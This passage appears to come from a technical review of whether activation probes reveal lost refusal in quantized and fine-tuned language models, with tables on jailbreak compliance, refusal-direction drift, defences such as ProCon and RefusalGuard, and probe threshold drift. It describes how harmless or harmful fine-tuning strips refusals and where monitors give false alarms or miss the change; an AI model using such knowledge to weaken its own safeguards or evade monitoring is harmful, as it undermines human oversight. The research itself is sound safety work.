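| 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.105 |
| 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.285 |
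| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Output: 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0.05 |

The mirrored version subtracts each error instead of adding it, so it has the opposite effect on the output. The shuffled version assigns the same six errors to different weights. Its total error is as large as in the real rounding, but the output barely changes. Kaya also made versions with Gaussian noise of matching size and versions with half and twice the real error. The table gives the change in harmful compliance for each version, in the setting where the model had shown a shift.

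| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Mirrored error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Three shuffled errors | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Three Gaussian errors | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

The shift grows roughly in proportion to the error and changes sign when the error does, although neither mirrored version on its own differs significantly from the original. The six random versions average +0.4 points in Qwen and −1.1 in Llama, both compatible with zero. The models therefore have no strong general tendency to become more or less compliant when their weights are disturbed, though Llama may have a slight one, since its three shuffled versions average about half the real shift.

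Six random draws are too few to show that real rounding errors affect refusal differently from random errors of the same size. The six results for Llama have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the real quantized copy is less than two standard deviations from their average. Kaya's confidence intervals account for the choice of requests but not the choice of random errors. Perhaps any error of this size raises or lowers refusal by several points, and each quantizer's error is just one example.

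Results from other quantizers fit that view. AWQ reproduced Qwen's shift (+4.8) but not Llama's (+1.0). MXFP4, another 4-bit format, lowered Llama's compliance by 16.0 points but did not change Qwen's forced-start result. Q4_K_M shifted neither model. In Kadadekar's study, no Q4_K_M copy changed by more than 2.7 points on the judge's labels either. Standard quality checks would miss some of these shifts. The Llama version with half the error predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the original, but its compliance with the jailbreaks was already 5.8 points lower.

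### Projections that move when behaviour does not

Kaya next tested whether the projection onto the original refusal direction reveals these shifts. For each request, the software recorded the projection at the point where the model starts to generate and compared it with the original model's value. If the projection tracks refusal, it should fall in Qwen2.5-3B, which complied more, and rise in Llama-3.2-3B, which complied less.

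Both models changed as predicted, and the mirrored errors changed them in the opposite way. The results from these two copies alone would have looked like a success. The table adds other copies and settings.

| Version and setting | Change in projection | Change in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit, forced start | −0.80 | +6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MXFP4, forced start | −0.61 | −0.7 |
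| Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit, free start | −1.42 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit, free start | +0.13 | −10.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit, forced start | +0.11 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, twice the error, free start | −0.33 | −17.8 |

Qwen's projection dropped most in the free start, where its compliance did not change significantly. The MXFP4 copy's projection fell three quarters as much as the default copy's, again with no change in compliance. In Llama, the 4-bit copy's projection rose by about the same amount in both settings, but its behaviour changed in only one. The Llama version with twice the error refused the most, yet its projection fell. A release check that flagged lower projections would have raised at least two false alarms, and it would have flagged the most cautious Llama version as less safe.

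The rank correlation between the change in projection and the change in compliance was −0.44 (p = 0.10) across 15 versions of Qwen in the forced start, and −0.54 (p = 0.047) across 14 versions of Llama in the free start. Both correlations have the expected sign, and samples this small can miss a moderate relationship. But the Llama result would not be significant after correcting for testing two models. Several versions also use multiples of the same rounding error, so the effective number of observations is smaller than 14 or 15.

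The projection may therefore carry some information about refusal, but far too little to judge a single copy. Kaya also measured the projection only on the requests from the behavioural tests, all of which were harmful, so it could have fallen in Qwen for harmless requests too.

### Counting danger words before the answer

The *Silent Alarm* protocol (Prosvirnin and colleagues, July 2026) estimates which words a model is close to outputting just before it answers, without using the refusal direction. It uses the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced earlier in 2026. For each layer, the researchers calculate a matrix that describes how a small change in the activation there affects the final layer, averaged over 100 ordinary texts. Multiplying an activation by this matrix approximates its contribution to the final layer, and the model's output step converts the result into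 a score for every token in the vocabulary.

The protocol takes the 100 top-scoring tokens in each layer at the last position of the prompt. It counts how many belong to a fixed list of safety words, such as "illegal", "dangerous" and "cannot", and adds up the counts over all layers. SafetyAUC is the AUROC of this total for 313 harmful requests against 320 harmless requests with alarming vocabulary. A second list, with words such as "sure" and "step", gives a corresponding value for compliance, ComplAUC. The two combine into a measure called Safety Headroom:

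Safety Headroom = SafetyAUC − (ComplAUC − 0.5)

It falls if safety words become less typical of harmful requests or compliance words become more typical of them. The researchers applied the protocol to six models at 16, 8 and 4 bits and had an automatic grader score the answers. The table compares the 16-bit and 4-bit versions.

| Model | SafetyAUC | Change in headroom | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
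| Gemma-2-9B | 0.975 → 0.975 | −0.013 | 2.2 → 2.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 → 0.854 | −0.088 | 20.4 → 18.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 → 0.969 | −0.052 | 4.8 → 4.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 → 0.973 | −0.044 | 6.7 → 5.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, extra safety training | 0.976 → 0.979 | 0.000 | 34.5 → 32.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, refusal direction removed | 0.593 → 0.679 | +0.073 | 90.4 → 87.5 |

Headroom fell noticeably in the three ordinary Qwen models, but none of the six 4-bit copies gave more harmful answers than its original. Prosvirnin and colleagues interpret the falls as early signs of damage that has not yet affected the answers, but they could equally be false alarms. To tell which, the researchers would need copies that did become more harmful, or evidence that the three Qwen copies comply sooner than their originals under stronger jailbreaks. Among all 12 quantized copies, the largest rise in harmful answers was 2.9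 points, in the 8-bit copy of the model with extra safety training. That copy's SafetyAUC changed by only 0.001.

That model also shows how hard the answers are to score. It typically tells the user that the request is illegal and then offers a safer alternative. The grader may rate such a long reply as harmful, and a search for refusal phrases found none.

It is hard to tell what SafetyAUC measures because its word list includes both words for danger and words that models use to refuse, such as "cannot" and "apologize". The low score after removing the refusal direction might mean that the model no longer recognises harm, as the researchers believe, or only that it no longer prepares a refusal, which is what the removal was supposed to achieve. Counting the two kinds of words separately would help to distinguish these explanations.

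### Why an unchanged angle is compatible with fewer refusals

The simplest explanation is that some requests lie close to the boundary between refusing and answering. Suppose a model refuses any request whose projection onto the refusal direction exceeds 5. Suppose also that projections average 0 for harmless requests, 10 for plain harmful requests and 5.5 for jailbreaks, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. If a copy's direction has the same length as the original and a cosine of 0.98 with it, 98 per cent of the difference between the groups still lies along the original direction.

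| Change | Jailbreak average | Jailbreaks refused | Plain harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.50 | 69% | 100% |
| 2% of the signal lost | 5.39 | 65% | 100% |
| All projections also fall by 0.3 | 5.09 | 54% | 100% |

The first change lowers the refusal rate by 4 points, although the cosine is almost 1. The second lowers it by another 11 points and doesn't affect the cosine, because it is the same for all requests. Shifts like these could explain changes in refusal as large as those Kaya found. But they are a poor explanation for Llama-3.2-1B, whose measured refusals fell from 94 to 26 per cent. Most of its requests would have to lie just above the boundary, which seems unlikely for a model that refused nearly all of them.

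Larger losses could arise in the layers after the measurement, since quantization changes those layers too and they may respond less to the signal even if it is intact. Banterhearts measured the direction at about 65 per cent of the model's depth. In the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, the average error in the safety-associated dimensions kept growing beyond that point, from 0.04 at layer 3 to 0.14 at layer 10 and 0.22 at layer 13 of 16. Activations usually grow with depth too, so the error may have grown less relative to their size.

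Intervening on a copy would test this explanation, but neither Kadadekar nor Kaya did so. Banterhearts proposes amplifying the direction in a copy that has lost refusals. If the refusals returned, the later layers would still be responding to the direction, and the signal would have been too weak. If they did not, the cause would probably be in those layers or in another direction that contributes to refusal. Prosvirnin and colleagues mention a related experiment in which restoring the original weights in a few layers of a 4-bit model noticeably changed its behaviour, but they give no figures.

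The difference can also arise after the first token, where measuring the direction at the end of the prompt cannot detect it. When Kaya let Qwen2.5-3B begin its own answers to the plain harmful requests, the original complied with 1.6 per cent and the 4-bit copy with 4.3 per cent. That gap more than doubled when the software supplied the opening. With Llama-3.2-3B, the 10.3-point shift on the jailbreak prompts instead shrank to 1.3 points when every answer had to begin with the same stock phrase, so the shift depends on how the model itself begins its answer.

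## Fine-tuned models: what the probe shows at two places in the prompt

Quantization leaves the refusal direction almost unchanged. Fine-tuning moves it much further and affects refusal more. A model that answers fewer than 1 per cent of harmful requests can end up answering most of them after fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless examples. Fine-tuned copies are therefore a better test of whether activations can reveal a loss of refusal.

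### Drift during ordinary training

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on 6,659 reasoning examples and 10,000 examples from Alpaca. At several points during training, they used difference in means to extract the refusal direction again in every layer and measured its cosine similarity to the original direction. The similarity fell in all three models, most sharply during the first of ten passes through the data. The direction drifted strongly in the deep layers of all three models, but in Qwen it drifted most in the middle layers.

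Du and colleagues guessed that this drift was one reason why fine-tuned models refuse less, so they tried to prevent it. Their method, ProCon, adds a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + α · Σ |z − z₀|

Here z is the projection of an activation onto the original refusal direction, and z₀ is its value before training. The sum covers every layer and every token of the training answers. A moderate penalty, with an α of 0.1 or 0.2, stays on throughout training. A strong penalty, with an α of 1 or 2, hampers learning if it stays on, so Du and colleagues applied it only at the start of training.

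The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over six tests, four of them jailbreaks. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase.

| Version | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.1 | 5.7 | 18.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2 | 71.3 | 69.1 |
| Moderate penalty | 28.8 | 62.7 | 36.3 |
| Strong penalty, early only | 20.5 | 37.9 | 33.5 |
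| Strong early penalty and 1,000 safety examples | 12.9 | 9.2 | 17.6 |

The penalty had little effect on performance. Llama 2's accuracy on the reasoning task rose from 41.6 per cent to 66.0 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning and to 66.4 per cent with the early penalty. The safety examples explain part of the result in the last row, since they lowered Llama 2's rate to 35.3 per cent on their own.

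These results show that limiting movement along the refusal direction helps preserve refusal. They are weaker evidence that the drift causes the loss of refusal, because the penalty also limits how much training changes the model in general. A rival method called SWAT lowered Llama 3's rate to 31.4 per cent, further than the early penalty did, without using the refusal direction. It shifts more of the learning to parts of the network where changes do less harm to safety. Testing an equally strong penalty along random directions would show how much the choice of direction matters.

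### Drift under harmful training

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, observed the same kind of drift after training on only ten harmful examples. They represent refusal by a concept cone instead of a single direction, extract the cone again during training, and measure how far the space it spans has turned:

drift = 1 − (cos θ₁ + … + cos θₖ) / k

Here θ denotes the angles between the old and new spaces, and *k* is the number of dimensions. With one dimension, the drift is 1 minus the absolute cosine between the two directions. During standard fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B, the drift rose from 0 to 0.31 and the attack success rate rose from 7 to 41 per cent. Both rose at every checkpoint, as any two quantities that grow throughout training would.

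RefusalGuard is designed to prevent the drift. It keeps the model's weights frozen and learns small edits to its activations, penalising only the part of each edit that lies in the original refusal space. The table shows the effect of varying the penalty's strength in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Penalty | Drift | Attack success (%) | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 41 | 0.781 |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 27 | 0.779 |
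| 0.05 | 0.15 | 17 | 0.776 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 12 | 0.772 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 9 | 0.764 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 7 | 0.749 |

The rows differ only in the penalty, and the strongest penalty keeps the attack success rate where it was before training. This suggests that the learned edits weaken refusal largely by moving activations within the refusal space. The result may not extend to ordinary fine-tuning, because weight changes can also affect how later layers respond.

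The paper's main comparison is harder to interpret because LoRA and RefusalGuard train different parts of the system, so the penalty is not the only difference between them. After training on the ten harmful examples, LoRA copies of Llama-3.1-8B answered 69 to 75 per cent of harmful prompts, depending on the benchmark, and RefusalGuard copies answered at most 2 per cent. In this test, the RefusalGuard copies were also less accurate on GSM8K, scoring 67 per cent compared with 76 per cent for LoRA.

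### 138 copies of eight models

Cao and colleagues tested whether the activations of fine-tuned copies still separate harmful from harmless requests, which drift alone does not show. They applied frozen probes from eight original models to 138 fine-tuned copies, at the last token of the request and the last token of the template.

The original models have 8 to 32 billion parameters. One of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Cao and colleagues trained each model with LoRA on five harmless datasets, using three random seeds, which gave 120 copies. They also fully fine-tuned two models on three of the datasets, which gave another 18.

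Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca contain varied instructions and answers, while GSM8K contains school mathematics problems and MedQA contains medical exam questions. The 720 harmful requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench, and 432 were used to fit the probes and 288 to test the copies. The harmless requests were divided in the same way. A judge model labelled each answer to a harmful request as a refusal, a deflection (such as a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance or incoherent text. Only compliance counted as harmful. A second judge agreed with the first in 98 per cent of cases on whether an answer complied, though no person checked the labels.

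The paper counts refusal as weakened when harmful compliance rises by at least 10 points, which happened in 84 of the 138 copies. The effect depended heavily on the type of training data. Among the seven models other than the mixture-of-experts model, LoRA training on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 copies, training on Dolly in 18, and training on Code-Alpaca in 15. GSM8K and MedQA left refusal nearly intact, except that GSM8K raised OLMo-2-13B's harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points. Copies of the same model trained on the same data with different random seeds differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

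Fine-tuning on mathematics or medical data may not be safe in general. In this study, Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance was at most 1.4 per cent after training on either dataset, but Asif and Mohammadi Amiri report attack success rates of 33 to 39 per cent for the same model after LoRA training on the same two datasets. When Du and colleagues trained Llama 2 on GSM8K for ten passes, attack success rose from 6.1 to 51.4 per cent, although most of their tests were jailbreaks. Differences in the amount of training and in the test prompts probably explain much of this disagreement.

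### The request's last token: no loss

At the last token of the request, the frozen probe worked as well in every copy as in the original model. AUROC was at least 0.9987, and retention ranged from 0.97 to 1.13. One Ministral-8B copy answered 91.7 per cent of harmful requests, yet its retention was 1.03. Across all copies, retention at this position was almost unrelated to the rise in harmful compliance (rank correlation 0.16).

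In copies that refused less, the activation at the request's last token moved by a median of 0.54 times the distance between the original model's mean activations for harmful and harmless requests, and by up to 1.5 times that distance in some copies. But this movement did not bring the two groups closer together along the probe's direction.

The Alpaca copy that answered the bank robbery request therefore still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. The same is true of all 84 copies with weakened refusal, at least for requests like those used to fit the probes.

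### The template's last token: loss that follows refusal

At the template's last token, the frozen probe lost much of its separation. Median retention was 0.38 in copies with weakened refusal and 0.87 in the others. Retention also tended to be lower in copies with a larger rise in harmful compliance, with a rank correlation of −0.87 across all 138 copies.

| Original model | Harmful compliance before (%) | Copies with weakened refusal | Their harmful compliance (%) | Their retention | Retention of other copies |
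|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 9 of 15 | 34–59 | 0.27–0.34 | 0.89–1.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 9 of 15 | 23–34 | 0.44–0.53 | 0.62–0.89 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3 | 9 of 15 | 46–92 | 0.44–0.49 | 0.69–0.96 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3 | 4 of 15 | 18–24 | 0.33–0.37 | 0.42–0.94 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0 | 10 of 15 | 12–48 | 0.20–0.45 | 0.46–0.93 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4 | 7 of 15 | 13–36 | 0.35–0.49 | 0.51–0.85 |
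| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 | 9 of 15 | 13–22 | 0.57–0.76 | 0.88–0.99 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7 | 9 of 15 | 11–22 | 0.41–0.50 | 0.78–0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning | 0.7 | 9 of 9 | 54–84 | 0.23–0.26 | – |
| Qwen3-8B, full fine-tuning | 3.1 | 9 of 9 | 41–71 | 0.32–0.41 | – |

Within each model, every copy with weakened refusal had lower retention than every copy whose refusal had not weakened. This result depends partly on the 10-point criterion, since it holds in seven of the eight models with a 5-point criterion and in six with a 15-point criterion.

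In copies with weakened refusal, separation fell because the distance between the mean scores of harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 0.53 times its original value, and the spread of the scores grew by a factor of 1.3. Scores for harmless requests stayed where they were, while scores for harmful requests moved towards them, some much further than others. The probe still ranked nearly all requests correctly, with an AUROC of at least 0.981.

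Cao and colleagues also tracked one seed of each LoRA run during training. The table gives medians for the 22 runs that ended with weakened refusal and the 18 that did not.

| Training steps | Retention, refusal weakened | Retention, refusal kept | Rise in harmful compliance where refusal weakened (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 9 |
| 50 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 18 |
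| 100 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 20 |
| 200 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 22 |

After 25 steps, or 200 training examples, most of the change in the probe reading had already happened, but less than half of the change in harmful compliance had.

### Which requests the copies answer

The probe's scores had usually moved furthest for the harmful requests that a copy answered. Cao and colleagues scaled these scores so that 0 is the original model's mean for harmless requests and 1 is its mean for harmful ones. At the template's last token, the median score was 0.39 for harmful requests that the copies answered and 0.62 for those they still refused. At the request's last token, the answered requests still scored 0.95.

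The copy's own scores at the template's last token distinguished answered from refused requests with a median AUROC of 0.70 to 0.96, depending on the model. The original model's scores for the same requests had a median AUROC of only 0.45 to 0.68. How close a request is to the boundary in the original model is therefore a poor guide to whether a fine-tuned copy will answer it. With quantization, requests near the boundary may account for many of the changes.

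The table shows three requests to Llama-3.1-8B before and after training on Alpaca.

| Subject of the request | Request's last token | Template's last token | The copy's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for collecting email addresses | 0.84 → 0.90 | 0.65 → 0.01 | Lists tools |
| Stealing personal information for fraud | 1.23 → 1.37 | 0.97 → 0.99 | "I can't help with that." |
| Growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home | 0.81 → 0.85 | 0.97 → 0.30 | Advises against it |

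The bacteria request lost most of its score, but the copy still declined it, giving a warning instead of the stock refusal. The same copy answered the bank robbery request, even though that request scored 0.52, well above the bacteria request. The score seems to reflect how inclined the model is to give a standard refusal, and that inclination usually, but not always, determines whether the user gets harmful help.

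### Do other probes and other requests agree?

The contrast between the two positions could depend on the type of probe or on the requests. The table gives median retention for several alternatives, first for copies whose refusal had weakened and then for the others.

| Reading | Request's last token | Template's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | 1.03 / 1.01 | 0.38 / 0.87 |
| Difference in means | 1.01 / 1.01 | 0.43 / 0.88 |
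| Refit probe | 1.03 / 1.02 | 0.67 / 0.95 |
| Frozen nonlinear probe | 1.02 / 1.01 | 0.51 / 0.90 |
| Pairs of equal length | 1.02 / 1.01 | 0.41 / 0.87 |
| XSTest pairs | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.80 / 0.96 |
| Requests from new sources | 0.84 / 0.94 | 0.46 / 0.89 |
| Unrelated property: request length | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.72 |

The difference in means at the template's last token corresponds to the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, so using it instead of a trained probe would have shown nearly the same pattern. At the request's last token, the difference in means is the harmfulness direction of Zhao and colleagues, and the separation along it did not fall.

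Refitting recovers only part of the separation lost at the template's last token, so drift of the direction cannot explain all of the loss. The general effect of fine-tuning on this token is not enough to explain it either. In each of the eight models, copies with weakened refusal ranked below the other copies on the harmfulness reading, but they did so on the request-length reading in only two.

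The claim that nothing is lost at the request's last token holds less well for harmful and harmless requests from sources the probes had never seen. On these requests, retention at that token fell to 0.84 in copies with weakened refusal, and AUROC fell by up to 0.07. The loss is still much smaller than at the template's last token.

XSTest is a more serious problem for using the template reading as a check. On its matched prompts, median retention at the template's last token was still 0.80 in copies with weakened refusal. In Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, these copies retained slightly more than the others (0.94 against 0.91, and 1.01 against 0.96), so the reading would not have revealed the weakened refusal in either model.

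### Levels do not transfer between models

Despite the correlation of −0.87, the same retention can go with different rates of harmful compliance. Qwen3-32B copies whose harmful compliance had risen by 11 to 20 points retained 0.57 to 0.76, while five Gemma-3-12B copies retained 0.42 to 0.50 with a rise of at most 8 points. A safety threshold based on the Gemma copies would therefore pass every Qwen3-32B copy.

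The best single retention cutoff for all 138 copies, chosen with the answers already known, is about 0.685, and it misclassifies 12 copies. Someone who ignored the activations and assumed that general instruction data weakens refusal, while mathematics and medical data does not, would also misclassify 12.

The probe reading is more useful for comparing copies of the same model. Within single models, the rank correlation between retention and the rise in harmful compliance ranged from −0.93 to −0.69. In OLMo-2-13B, the reading correctly placed the copies fine-tuned on GSM8K among the worst, which a guess based on the training data would have missed. In four cases, fine-tuning the same model on the same data weakened refusal with some random seeds but not others, and the reading ranked the resulting copies correctly each time.

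Models that write out their reasoning may need separate treatment. Cao and colleagues applied the same LoRA recipe to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and retention at the request's last token stayed between 1.01 and 1.04. At the template's last token, it fell to 0.60–0.70 after training on general instructions. But these copies almost stopped reasoning before they answered, so one could not attribute a change in compliance to refusal alone.

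### Training on harmful answers

Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful requests with compliant answers barely changes the harmfulness reading, even though such training, unlike training on harmless data, could remove the model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests. They suggest using the reading as a safeguard that keeps working in fine-tuned models.

In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B on 300 harmful examples. The trained copies complied with 97.0 to 98.5 per cent of HarmBench's cybersecurity requests. But new probes fitted on each copy distinguished harmful from harmless cybersecurity requests at the prompt's final token, with an AUROC above 0.97 in the late layers. Probe results for the originals and the copies were almost the same in every layer.

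This shows that the information is still present in models that refuse almost nothing. It is weaker evidence about whether the information has kept its original form or strength, because the AUROC comes from refit probes.

Tian and colleagues also found a failure that no reading taken before the answer can reliably detect. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on harmful code examples, then sorted 110 HarmBench requests by the probability that the answer would open with a refusal.

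| Probability of a refusal opening | Requests | Began as a refusal, then turned harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6–0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 32 | 22 |

Even when the model was at least 90 per cent likely to open with a refusal, more than two thirds of its answers went on to provide harmful content. The template's last token determines only the first token of the answer, so a probe reading there could look normal in such a copy. Consistent with this finding, the defence that Tian and colleagues propose keeps the model's first-token probabilities close to the original's and also trains it on complete refusals. The combination worked better than either part alone in all 15 pairings of model and benchmark.

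### Is the damage near the output?

If the distinction between harmful and harmless requests survives at the end of the request, fine-tuning must change something between that point and the answer. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, argue that harmless fine-tuning damages a narrow pathway near the output that normally turns a harmful request into a refusal. In their experiments, full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance from 6.2 to 75.4 per cent. With LoRA training, harmful compliance was 2.4 per cent after 100 examples and 44.8 per cent after 5,000.

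Part of their evidence concerns the weights. For each harmful request, they calculated how a small change in each weight would affect the log-probability of a refusal. They then found the combination of weight changes to which refusals were most sensitive. In part of the last layer, fine-tuning raised this peak sensitivity 11.2-fold for refusals, but only 1.2-fold for answers to science questions.

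However, the greater sensitivity may be a result of lost refusals, not their cause. When a model is almost certain to refuse, a small change to a weight hardly affects the log-probability of the refusal, so the measured sensitivity is close to zero, and it rises automatically as refusals become less likely. The damage to Llama also extended beyond refusal, since its MMLU score fell from 68.6 to 55.0. Qwen2.5-7B is better evidence of damage specific to refusal, because its MMLU score fell by less than 5 points while harmful compliance rose to 63.6 per cent.

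Guo and colleagues also looked at which words each layer's activation would favour if it went directly to the output step. In the fine-tuned copy, refusal words still gained strength from layer to layer, but compliance words rose earlier and higher. This is consistent with the evidence that part of the refusal signal survives fine-tuning.

In their causal experiment, they replaced the copy's activation at the position where the answer begins with the activation from the safer model, one layer at a time. Replacing it after the final layer restored 96.9 per cent of the safer model's preference for refusal words over compliance words. The model computes the first token of the answer from that final activation alone, so replacing it must restore nearly all of the preference, wherever the damage occurred. The experiment also replaced the whole activation, so it doesn't isolate the part that a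 probe reads. In Cao and colleagues' models, probe readings for copies with weakened refusal began to differ from those for copies without it between 30 and 69 per cent of the way through the layers, which suggests that the change starts well before the output.

Refusal is easy to restore. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to zero, and after training on 5,000, 50 safety examples were enough. Starting the answer with "I'm sorry" reduced harmful compliance from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in one copy and from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in another. Guo and colleagues see this as a sign that the model still represents harm. But an answer that begins with an apology may continue as a refusal even when the request is harmless, so their conclusion would need a test on harmless requests. The probe's readings at the request's last token are more direct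 evidence that the model still represents harm.

### Why would harmless training disturb refusal at all?

A model has billions of weights, and if refusal depends on only a few directions among them, an unrelated task should rarely push the weights along those directions. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain how training could still end up changing them. They approximate the movement of the weights after training time *t* as

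θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −t·g + ½t²·Hg

where g is the gradient of the training loss at the start and H describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Even if g has no component along the directions that matter for refusal, Hg can have one. Movement along those directions then grows with t². The damage grows with the square of the movement, and therefore with t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. If g did point along the sensitive directions, the damage would grow with t² and doubling the time would only quadruple it.

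The argument covers only early training, and damage here means a fall in the log-probability of the desired answers, not in the refusal rate. Measurements during training have not confirmed the rapid growth. In Cao and colleagues' runs, the rise in harmful compliance only doubled between steps 25 and 50, from 9 to 18 points. Either any t⁴ growth ended before then, or the refusal rate does not follow the quantity in the theory.

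Springer and colleagues tested a related prediction, that fine-tuning does more harm when it moves the weights further along the sensitive directions. They calculated an overlap score for seven training datasets and two small models. With full fine-tuning, the score mostly separated the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones, though it missed a subset of Alpaca chosen for its harmful effect. With LoRA there was no clear relationship, which is a considerable gap because Cao and colleagues used LoRA to make 120 of their 138 copies. The assumption that safety depends on a few directions in the weights is also disputed. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) cites work that could not cleanly separate the weight changes responsible for safety from those responsible for other abilities.

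The theory also predicts that keeping the weights away from a fixed set of sensitive directions will eventually fail, because those directions change during training. RefusalGuard's penalty protects a fixed space, yet it preserved most refusals. This suggests that the loss is less inevitable in practice than Springer and colleagues claim, but it doesn't refute the theory, because the penalty acts on activations instead of weights.

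### Why the template reading tracks refusal here

The simplest explanation is that every fine-tuning example trains the model to start a helpful answer, which it does at the template's last token. General instruction data contains many kinds of requests, so the model learns to begin a direct answer to almost anything. The request's last token comes earlier, and training puts less pressure on its activation to change as long as the model can still use it at later tokens.

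In the original models, the reading at the template's last token resembles a measure of the tendency to refuse. Cao and colleagues' probes there flagged 97 to 99 per cent of harmful requests from new sources, but also 47 to 83 per cent of harmless requests that looked harmful, which chat models often refuse. Probes at the request's last token flagged only 1 to 6 per cent of those harmless requests. One would therefore expect the template reading to fall in a copy that has become less inclined to refuse.

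These measurements were also more likely to reveal a relationship than those on quantized copies. Harmful compliance rose by as much as 84 points, whereas in Kaya's 4-bit copies it changed by about 10 points at most. Cao and colleagues compared 138 copies, and they also measured harmless requests, so they could distinguish a loss of refusal from a shift that affected all requests equally.

These results don't show that the change at the template's last token causes the loss of refusal, and Cao and colleagues don't claim that they do. Part of the relationship is unavoidable, because a copy that begins its answer with "1." where the original began with "I" must have a different activation at that position by the last layer. The reading also fell before harmful compliance had finished rising, but this timing doesn't establish causation. If a model refuses until some internal signal drops below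 a threshold, anything that declines along with that signal will appear to change before the behaviour does.

A direct test would restore only the lost component along the original refusal direction, at the template's last token in a fine-tuned copy, and count how many refusals return. The control would add an equally large component along a random direction. Nobody has yet reported this test on copies like those of Cao and colleagues, so although the reading correlates with weakened refusal, we don't know whether the lost component helps cause it.

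## Using a probe in a release check: thresholds and a worked decision

A release check has to end in a decision about one copy, and a correlation across many copies is not enough to make that decision. A team that uses a probe from the original model to decide must either keep the probe's original threshold or set a new one.

### Old thresholds on changed models

Shire and Kim trained linear probes to flag harmful prompts and set each probe's threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent on harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with a newer release and kept the probe and threshold. They tested 16 public updates, two of them on a second dataset, for 18 comparisons in total. Nine comparisons started from a base model, and the false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of them. The other nine mostly covered updates from one chat model to another. The rate at least doubled in two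 of these and fell by more than half in one.

| Update | False-alarm rate, relative to before | Harmful prompts flagged (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat | × 17.4 | 39.6 → 79.1 | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | × 6.8 | 41.3 → 68.1 | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | × 1.6 | 37.1 → 42.7 | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Llama-3-8B chat to Llama-3.1-8B chat | × 2.3 | 77.3 → 83.9 | 0.981 → 0.981 |
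| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.06 | 73.8 → 36.5 | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The last row is the most dangerous, because the probe missed far more harmful prompts while its AUROC hardly changed.

Most of these changes come from shifts in the mean and spread of the scores for harmless prompts. Suppose those scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1 per cent of them. If an update raises the mean to 0.5, the same threshold flags 3.4 per cent, and if the standard deviation also grows to 1.2, it flags 6.4 per cent. Shire and Kim reproduced the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5 per cent of 63 cases from the second group, using only the change in mean and spread. They did so in 73 per cent of cases using the mean alone.

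The change in the false-alarm rate also depends on which tokens the probe reads. In the table, which uses averages over many tokens, the update from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1 doubled the rate. When Shire and Kim read only the template's last token, the update at least halved it, although they had also reselected the layer and the probe's settings.

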